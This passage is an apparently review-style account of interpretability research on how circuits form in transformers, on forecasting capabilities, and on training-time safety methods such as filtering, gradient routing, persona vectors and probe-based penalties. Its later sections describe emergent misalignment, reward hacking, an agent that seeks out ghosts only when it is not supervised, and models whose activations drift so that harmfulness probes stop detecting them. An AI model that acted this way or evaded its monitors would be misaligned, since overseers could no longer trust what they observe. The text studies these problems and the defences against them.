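If a network has two weights and its loss is $x^2 + y^2$, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $x^2$ and $y$ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller reduces the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A lower LLC means that more changes to the weights barely change the loss, and in that sense the model is simpler. For a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint and measuring the average rise in loss.

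The reason to expect a link with phase transitions comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. A Bayesian learner with $n$ examples favours, to a good approximation, the solution with the lowest value of

$$n \times \text{loss} + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. Bayesian inference gives more weight to the simple solution up to about 20,000 examples, and to the complicated one after that. The switch is abrupt even though neither solution has changed. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so for transformers this is an analogy that needs testing.

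In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) through training, used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into stages, and then looked for changes in each stage.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
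|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, while the LLC fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The match is good, considering that the measure contains no information about induction heads. Studying a network through the stages of its training is called developmental interpretability. According to Barez and colleagues, later researchers using this approach applied the LLC to single attention heads and found a previously undescribed circuit for common token sequences with gaps in them.

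The LLC has weaknesses as a source of warnings. A plateau is visible only after the curve has moved past it, and researchers still have to work out what each stage means. The last stage had no interpretable change, and Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain why the LLC sometimes falls. They did find an early sign of the induction circuit. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form it began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. But they saw this by examining heads they already knew were important, which they had not identified using the LLC.

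### Structure before behaviour in language models

Researchers have found the same order of events for abilities closer to real language use. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words early in training. The models improved at judging difficult grammatical examples only afterwards. Barez and colleagues add that suppressing this attention structure delays the grammatical ability, which is evidence that the ability depends on it.

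*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar gap for facts about individual people. The models' ability to recall these facts did not improve during a long plateau in training, while attention heads were forming a circuit that gathers the parts of a person's name and retrieves the person's attributes. To test this, the researchers took attention patterns from a reference model at different points in its training and supplied them to another model as it learned. Patterns from later in the plateau helped more, which supports the view that the circuit forms during the plateau.

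### Whether the jumps are real

One objection to the whole enterprise is that abilities may not emerge suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's 2023 argument that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and then 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Steady improvement in the model then looks like a sudden jump in the score. If this explains most cases, companies can get their warning by scoring outputs more finely and don't need to look inside the model.

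Several studies have therefore repeated the analysis with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams using the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the model's probabilities. Performance still stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs of small models trained on addition. The runs split into successes and failures, with few in between, even under a continuous measure of error.

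*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a re-analysis of two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models on a total of twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. This is good evidence against jumps in benchmark scores across the models people use. It is weaker evidence about a single training run, because if each model improves abruptly but at a different point, a comparison of many models will look smooth. Similarly, a single model's average loss can fall steadily even if the model learns many skills abruptly at different times.

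The scoring objection holds for some abilities but not others. It does not explain grokking, where the test loss itself drops suddenly, or the formation of induction heads, where in-context learning changes abruptly on a measure calculated from losses. But a coarse score can make a circuit look like an early warning when the ability is improving at the same time. When Aoyama and colleagues tracked induction heads, the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs rose slightly after the heads formed. The rank of the correct token among the model's guesses, a finer measure, improved at about the same time as the heads formed.

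### Predicting induction heads before training starts

Almost all the evidence from grokking, the LLC, grammar and facts is retrospective. Researchers analysed a mechanism after it had formed, chose a measure that fitted it, and applied that measure to saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly all the evidence for early warnings. A prospective test is harder to pass because researchers must commit to a forecast before they see the outcome.

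Aoyama and colleagues come closer to this by predicting when induction heads form from settings that are known before training begins. They used 35 models. They trained 29 of these themselves, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and took the other six from Pythia, a public family of models that goes up to 7 billion parameters in this study. The important settings were the batch size $B$, which is the number of passages the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, which is the number of tokens in each passage. The number of updates before induction heads start to form is approximately

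$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Three runs with those settings averaged about 3,200 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23%, but each update uses twice as much text, so the token count rises by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and raises the token count by 30%. The number of parameters made no detectable difference.

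The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the researchers had fitted the formula to these same models. In a fairer test, they repeatedly fitted it to 28 models and predicted the token counts for the other seven. These predictions explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in when the heads formed.

Induction heads form earlier with longer contexts here, which seems to contradict the proof by Muşat and colleagues that the waiting time grows with the square of the list's length. The results differ because they come from different kinds of data. In ordinary text, a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. It also makes the right earlier token harder to find, but Aoyama and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this in language modelling.

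They also studied how much repetition the data must contain. In natural text, a larger share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads strengthen faster and end up stronger, but had no significant effect on when they started to form. The researchers then trained 60 models on generated text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that bring back an earlier token A, which B followed the first time. Reliability is how often B follows A again. Induction heads formed only above a boundary that the researchers fitted as

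$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, B must follow about 37% of the time for the heads to form. If only 1% are, B must follow about 89% of the time. Reliability matters more than frequency. The heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although both datasets contain the same number of fully repeated pairs.

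In a further experiment with nine artificial languages, repetition alone did not produce clear induction heads, however much of it there was. They formed only when each token also influenced which token came next. Whether words fell into categories and how much their frequencies varied mattered only near the boundary between data that produced induction heads and data that did not.

This forecast takes little effort, has a long lead time, and doesn't require researchers to examine the model's internals. Without circuit research, nobody would have known to look for induction heads or how to measure them. But the formula gives only one prediction for each configuration. A company cannot use it to detect that a particular run is ahead of schedule, or that a capability nobody has studied is about to appear.

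### An alarm for individual runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether one part of the induction circuit can warn of a new capability. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting weights. Howe recorded a warning when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed threshold, and counted the capability as present once the model was clearly better at predicting repeated sequences in two consecutive tests.

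Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the capability. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, and five had only one layer. Most research on early warnings lacks such runs, which are needed to measure how often a warning would be false.

The capability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm. Runs with earlier alarms also gained the capability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the training loss ordered the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change that was already happening. The slight improvement in the model's copying before the jump did not predict when the jump would happen. None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm.

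Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new configurations, forecasting that the capability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Test | Arrivals within the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, runs not used for calibration | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

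The rule failed in two further experiments. In the first, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The alarm then went off in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time as the internal signal removed the false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. The best alarm therefore combined an internal signal with a test of the model's outputs.

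In the second, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and capability. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the way to the capability, so an alarm at step 5,000 would put the capability at about step 5,950. From this, Howe made a new rule, which predicts that the capability will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule held in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used to design it.

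This is the strongest evidence so far that knowledge of a circuit can give advance notice of an ability. It meets all the conditions for a useful warning, but only for one simple ability in very small models. Public checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events but are too far apart to measure the lead. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 has a previous-token head but cannot copy, and the next checkpoint Howe examined is at 21 billion. Pythia's checkpoints also show that the formula from Aoyama and colleagues is imprecise. For Pythia's settings, it predicts induction heads at about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found none at 1.07 billion and strong ones at 2.1 billion. The formula's correlation of 0.986 is compatible with errors of that size because it was measured across models with enormously different settings.

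A company training a frontier model would face harder problems. It would need to know the precursor of the capability it feared, and nobody knows the precursors of most such capabilities. It would also need many comparable runs to calibrate the alarm, including some in which the capability cannot form, but it usually trains its largest model only once. In Howe's experiments on grokking, an alarm that Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms in ordinary runs no longer gave advance warning when the training method changed. Another measure, which needed no knowledge of the task, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test because it was largely detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure.

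The precursor itself may also appear abruptly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of how a head learns to copy the previous token, the same step that Howe's alarm detects. In their model, attending evenly to everything and attending only to the previous token are competing solutions. With the softmax used in standard transformers, the favoured solution jumps from one to the other at about 300 training examples. With a simplified form of attention without softmax, the copying pattern develops gradually. The theory covers a single layer and varies the amount of data instead of following one run through time, but it suggests that looking for earlier precursors will not always give more warning.

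### Forecasts that use no circuits

Researchers can also forecast capabilities from behaviour alone, so circuit-based alarms should be judged against these methods. Barez and colleagues describe one such method, by Snell and colleagues (2024), which relies on the fact that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of data and measure how far the point of emergence shifts. They then fit a curve, called an emergence law, and use it to estimate when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. The law predicted whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times more compute.

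Within a single run, compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, so Howe's alarm warns of a capability that appears at about 1.2 times the current compute. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a factor of four is much more useful to a company deciding whether to train a larger model. An emergence law also requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but researchers must name the capability in advance and have training data for it, which they may be reluctant to use if the capability is dangerous. The advantage of Howe's alarm is that it responds to what is happening in the current run.

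Other forecasts estimate how often a model will do something it can already do. Barez and colleagues cite work that estimates the risk of rare harmful behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, by extrapolating from the highest probabilities found in a small sample of queries. The extrapolation worked for up to a thousand times as many queries. Such estimates may matter as much for deployment decisions as knowing when the ability first formed, and they require no access to circuits.

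### Predicting emergent misalignment

Internal signals look more competitive in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on narrow but harmful material, such as insecure code, sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is hard to predict from the training data because the data may have nothing to do with the resulting behaviour.

Barez and colleagues report that persona features, which correspond to character traits, predict whether a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. They also describe closely related work on persona vectors for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector. Before fine-tuning began, researchers could also measure how strongly the training data pointed along the vector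 and flag datasets or single examples likely to produce the trait.

Tracking the model's direction for malice gives more useful warning than any of the circuit-based alarms, and it applies to a behaviour that safety researchers worry about. It does not require knowing how a circuit forms. The direction already exists before fine-tuning, so researchers can find it by comparing activations and then watch whether it grows stronger. They cannot do this for an ability the model does not yet have, because there is no such direction to find.

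## Whether knowledge of circuit formation can shape training

A company that expects its training data to make a model malicious can drop the data, change which weights learn from it, or counteract its effect during training. Researchers have tried all three, but the methods built for safety have relied much less on circuit research than the smeared-key architecture, which was tested on small models for scientific purposes. Designing that architecture clearly required knowing how a circuit forms, because nobody would blend neighbouring keys without knowing what a previous-token head does for an induction head.

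### Leaving knowledge out of the data

The simplest approach is to remove text about a dangerous subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of keywords. For the first 500 billion tokens, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. For the last 50 billion, they compared this strict filter with a looser one that passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

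The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general benchmarks. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored close to chance when they judged each answer separately and somewhat better when they saw all the options. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant to relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text and doesn't require finding a circuit. Its effect wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

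Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker with the right data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be the obstacle, since the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they derived theirs from cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt, and the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced that ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. Filtering seems to suit facts better than tendencies, since models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from almost any text.

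Filtering whole documents is crude, because a useful article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The more effective version of the method replaced each medical token with a blank marker and never required the model to predict the original token.

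At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Both gaps widened with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards. After the same training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

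Interpretability did contribute to this method. Rathi and Radford identified medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They selected 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine, and counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label could spread to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" was caught and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on its labels. All of this used knowledge of what a finished model represents, not of how the representation formed.

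### Choosing where the model learns

Filtering fails when the labels are bad, because every dangerous document that slips through teaches the whole network. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, tolerates such mistakes better. It sets aside part of the network for the unwanted material and deletes that part after training. In a simple version, call the reserved weights $\theta_f$ and the rest $\theta_r$. Each training example then updates them by

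$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f}, \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\, m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_r}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the mask $m$ is 0 for examples labelled dangerous and 1 otherwise.

A made-up case shows why missing labels do less damage here than when filtering data. Suppose a dangerous skill has strength $f + r$, where $f$ is one reserved weight and $r$ is one ordinary weight. Both start at zero, and training pushes their sum to 1. Labelled dangerous examples update only $f$, while unlabelled ones update both weights. If half the dangerous examples are labelled, $f$ grows twice as fast as $r$, and training ends with $f = 2/3$ and $r = 1/3$. Deleting $f$ then removes two thirds of the skill. If the labelled half were filtered out instead, the unlabelled half would still push the sum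 to 1, though more slowly, and the model would keep the whole skill.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part handles a subject, unlabelled examples of it produce little error, so training does little to teach the subject to the rest of the model. A memorising circuit leaves little error to drive the formation of an induction circuit in much the same way. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream. Afterwards the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also aligned with that dimension, although the researchers had not routed them.

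They then tried to remove knowledge about viruses from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the damage was hardly selective at first. After a short repair on general text and some retraining on two virology documents, the increases fell to 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on general text. The virology knowledge was harder to restore than the rest, but the remaining gap is modest.

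Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They also switched off the reserved weights while the model read text that was certainly safe, so that it learned to work without them. At equal performance on other subjects, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, though training took 6% more compute. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge, compared with 13 million when a standard method had removed it after training. Strict filtering also raised the requirement to 92 million tokens, so the advantage of routing over strict filtering is that the model keeps more knowledge of other subjects.

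Barez and colleagues describe the smeared-key experiment as the forerunner of gradient routing. Both methods control where a mechanism forms, but designing a smeared key requires knowing the circuit, while gradient routing requires only labels and a chosen location in the network. Cloud and colleagues say that developers do not need to reverse-engineer the whole network if they can control the few mechanisms that matter for safety.

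### Holding a trait in place during fine-tuning

Persona vectors come from the finished model's activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from nothing more than a description of the trait. It collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

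Researchers can then use $v$ as a steering vector, but they can extract it only once the model is able to act out the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that no "evil" vector could be extracted from OLMo-3 7B, an open model, after 4 billion tokens of training, because its answers were incoherent, or after 8 billion, because its answers made sense but were not evil.

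Researchers can use the vector to limit how much fine-tuning changes a trait, as well as to monitor the change. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose a dataset rewards a malice level of 5 and the model starts at 1. If the researchers supply the missing 4 with the vector, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't push its weights in that direction. When they remove the vector, the model returns to 1.

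In practice the cancellation is incomplete. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audited the method on several open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised the trait's frequency from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. It also changed how readily the models refused harmful requests, usually for the better, though not in a Llama model steered for sycophancy. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

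### The order of tasks

The closest link between circuit formation and a practical method comes from work on curricula, the order of a model's training data. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two conflicting tasks, copying the first token of a five-token string and copying the last. Four solved examples in the prompt showed which task applied. The balanced curriculum used both tasks equally throughout, while in the imbalanced one, copying the last token made up 90% of the data at first and 50% at the end.

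All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to handle new strings. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models did, and the rest mostly memorised. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task while continuing to do the other. The imbalanced models learned to refuse only the intended task, while the balanced ones started refusing both.

Ablation showed why. The researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average and measured the accuracy that remained:

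| Curriculum | Copy the first token | Copy the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | 2% | 99% |
| Balanced | 52% | 43% |

In the balanced models, both tasks depended on the attention layer. In the imbalanced models, only one did, and the other ran mainly through the second layer's MLP. Refusal training built on existing pathways, so when the tasks shared a pathway, refusals on one task spread to the other. Under other settings, a few balanced models did separate the tasks, and separation was still linked to cleaner refusal.

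A second experiment used an invented language with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". One group of models saw rule-breaking sentences at a constant rate of 40% during training. The other group saw about the same total, but few early on and many later. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups wrote almost no rule-breaking text when generating freely. But when a prompt was designed to trigger a particular rule, the second group, which had learned the rules before seeing many violations, broke them less often, a difference that a developer who sampled only free text would have missed.

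These are toy models, whereas a language model learns thousands of overlapping skills at once, so it is unclear how a developer would decide which to teach first. Earlier findings that skills learned at the same time end up in the same place in the model helped motivate the study, but someone could have tried different orders and noticed the cleaner refusals without examining the models' internals.

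| Method | Largest model discussed | Main result | Could it have been designed without knowing how a circuit forms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Resists 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning | Yes |
| Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Learning of medicine slowed 7,000-fold | Yes, but known features supplied the labels |
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion | Removes a subject even with incomplete labels | Yes |
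| Persona vectors | 14 billion | Partly prevents an unwanted trait | Yes, but it needs a direction for the trait |
| Task order | Two to four layers | Refusal training affects only its target | Yes, though research on learning order suggested it |

Research on circuit formation has so far been better at explaining these methods than at producing them. The explanations have some practical use. For example, if shared circuits cause excessive refusals, a developer could check for them before fine-tuning. But the methods that work best on the largest models draw least on explanations of circuit formation like the one for induction heads.

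### What filtering misses

All the data-based methods require a developer to predict what a change to the data will do. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that such predictions can fail for details such as names and contact information. Removing some people's details caused the model to memorise those of others, and adding details increased memorisation of other people's by up to 7.5 times. Whether a model memorises a sequence evidently depends on what similar text is in its training data, so a company that deletes one person's details on request may expose someone else's.

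In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. When they fine-tune a second model on those numbers, it sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too. A filter that looks for text about cats would not catch this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that researchers have found the effect in models including GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 class, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. If that is right, the danger is narrower than it first appeared. This is hard to settle for the OpenAI models because the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

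When the training data gives no clue that a model will learn an unwanted behaviour, signals inside the model may still help. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied models that became sycophantic after training on preference data in which no single example looked sycophantic. Changing the data or the ordinary loss did not prevent this. They then added a penalty based on how much the model's preference between two answers depends on its internal representation of sycophancy. Without any change to the data, the penalty reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. It discourages the model from preferring an answer because it is flattering, but leaves the model able to recognise flattery.

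### Joining the pieces

Barez and colleagues propose a loop that would connect monitoring to action during a training run:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, such as a test score or a progress measure.
2. Set its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. When it does, intervene by changing the data, the architecture or the regularisation, or by returning to an earlier checkpoint.
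4. Test the model again, and keep testing in case the capability comes back.

No published system appears to run the whole loop at scale. "Persona Vectors" demonstrates each step for fine-tuning, but only separately. Fel and colleagues' method also comes close. It sets a limit on an internal quantity and penalizes the model during training for exceeding it. But the penalty always applies, so nobody has to decide when the limit has been breached or how to respond, and the language-model experiments concern training after pretraining. Howe's alarm could serve as the first step for pretraining, but only for one simple ability in tiny models.

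Companies may have gone further in private. Barez and colleagues note that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are much harder to fine-tune than comparable models, and that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them.

### Training against an internal signal

The loop has a risk built into it. Suppose a probe detects harmful content and a developer adds its score to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{probe score}$$

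with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Training lowers the total by whatever route is easiest. It may make the model less harmful, or it may just change the activations so that the probe stops noticing. Fel and colleagues call the latter circumvention, a word they chose because it doesn't imply that anything intends to hide.

They distinguish three forms. For example, a probe might read the first of two numbers, where harmful text originally gives (1, 0) and harmless text gives (0, 0). In the first form, harmful text drifts to (0, 1), so the old probe reads 0, as it does for harmless text, but a new probe would work. In the second, harmful text becomes (0, 0), and this layer no longer carries the information. In the third, the first number becomes +1 for half of all harmful texts and −1 for the other half. Its average is then zero for both harmful and harmless text, so a linear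 probe fails, but squaring the number reveals the difference.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that drift does happen. The researchers took models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them against probes for harmfulness. When the probe stayed fixed, the activations soon moved to its safe side, but the model remained harmful. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and a fresh probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. The same approach made a 14-billion-parameter model more honest under pressure. However, the results were not always what a developer would want. When asked how to make a bomb, one model interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

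Other work also finds that whether a probe keeps working depends on how the model is trained. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that the original probe kept working after training on preferences between answers, but not after training that penalised the probe score directly. A retrained probe recovered in both cases. Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task). When training could adjust the activations to lower the probe's score, the hacking stopped but the original probe deteriorated badly. The probe stayed largely reliable when its score served only as a reward for what the model wrote.

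They got even better results on harmfulness by having a frozen copy of the original model read the new model's answers and scoring the copy's activations. Changes inside the new model can affect these scores only by changing its answers. This method outperformed the continuously updated probes at the same level of usefulness, and harmfulness remained easier to detect in the trained model.

Another option is gradient routing, which leaves the loss unchanged. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts, but the reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, the supervised ones, and the agent could see which these were. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts in supervised episodes and seek out nearby ones in the rest. The researchers instead used the supervised episodes to route the two behaviours into separate modules, then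 kept only the diamond module. With 5% of episodes supervised, this did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

The evidence therefore weighs against a blanket rule that developers should never train on internal signals. It is much weaker for the case that worries safety researchers most, which is deception that leaves no trace in the output. Refitting a probe requires correctly labelled examples, and these are much harder to get for such deception than for toxic text. In the honesty experiment, the labelled lies came from models instructed to lie. Nobody has shown that a probe refitted on such examples would still detect a model that deceives without being told to, after training against the probe's signal.

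## The argument from understanding to safety

If people can see how a model reaches its decisions, they can better judge whether it is behaving safely. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) gives this as the basic reason for using interpretability to make AI safe. This is a sensible starting point, but understanding a network prevents harm only when someone uses that understanding, and many things have to go right first.

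A theory of impact is an account of how a piece of research could lead to a good outcome. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, collected about twenty of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). In several, a company audits a finished model for misalignment, or just for deception, and deploys it only if the result is reassuring. Several others concern training, when interpretability might help researchers foresee a sudden jump in ability or stop a run that is going wrong. Others are social. For example, rival companies might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. A small discussion group rated the list and ranked highest the idea that interpretability speeds up other safety research by showing why a model gives bad answers. Auditing for deception came second. Nanda warned readers not to take these ratings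 seriously.

Most of the theories rely on some of the same premises:

1. Explanations can be faithful, meaning that they describe the computation the model really performs.
2. They can cover the behaviours that matter for safety.
3. They can arrive in time and work on frontier models.
4. They reveal things that behavioural evaluation misses.
5. Developers will act on them.
6. Knowing how a circuit formed tells researchers more than knowing the finished circuit.

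Only the theories about training need the premise about how circuits form. The other five premises form a chain, so the argument needs all of them to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be about a 33% chance that all five hold. This calculation treats each premise as either true or false, but each can also hold in part.

### Whether explanations can be faithful

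*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's most ambitious goal as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Networks trained on group operations are a good test of whether researchers can recognise a correct specification. They are small enough to check exhaustively, and three teams explained the same kind of network in three different ways.

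The task is like shuffling five cards, which can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the two in order. It has one hidden layer and no attention heads, so it is far simpler than a transformer, and researchers can run it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda published the first explanation in 2023. Matrices can represent the shuffles, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. They proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them and picks the shuffle that matches the result. Their evidence included ablations.

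Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up and disagreed. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign of matrix multiplication. Instead, many neurons check where a single card ends up. One of their examples checks whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place $i$, and the second shuffle moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1. The neuron's input is then

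$$(2i - 6) + (6 - 2j) = 2(i - j)$$

This is zero exactly when $i = j$, meaning the card moves from place 5 to place 1. If $i = 4$ and $j = 2$, the input is 4, so the neuron fires and the network can rule out every shuffle that moves the card from place 5 to place 1. If $i = 2$ and $j = 4$, the input is −4. The neuron turns negative values into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed for that case. There are 25 pairs of places, and once the network rules out enough of them, only one answer is left.

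Odd predictions from this account held in 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both parts of the input should do no harm, because the sum is still zero in the same cases, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one part should make the network fail, and accuracy fell to 0%. Letting neurons output the absolute value of their input, instead of cutting off negative values, should make them cleaner detectors. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

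*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams' explanations were incomplete. The first left out the neurons' non-linear step. The second explained when a neuron's input is zero, but many different weights satisfy that condition, and some of them would make a bad network. In the new account, the network does contain the matrices, but each one only rearranges a small set of vectors. The simplest set for this task has five evenly spaced vectors, so rearranging them mirrors rearranging the five cards.

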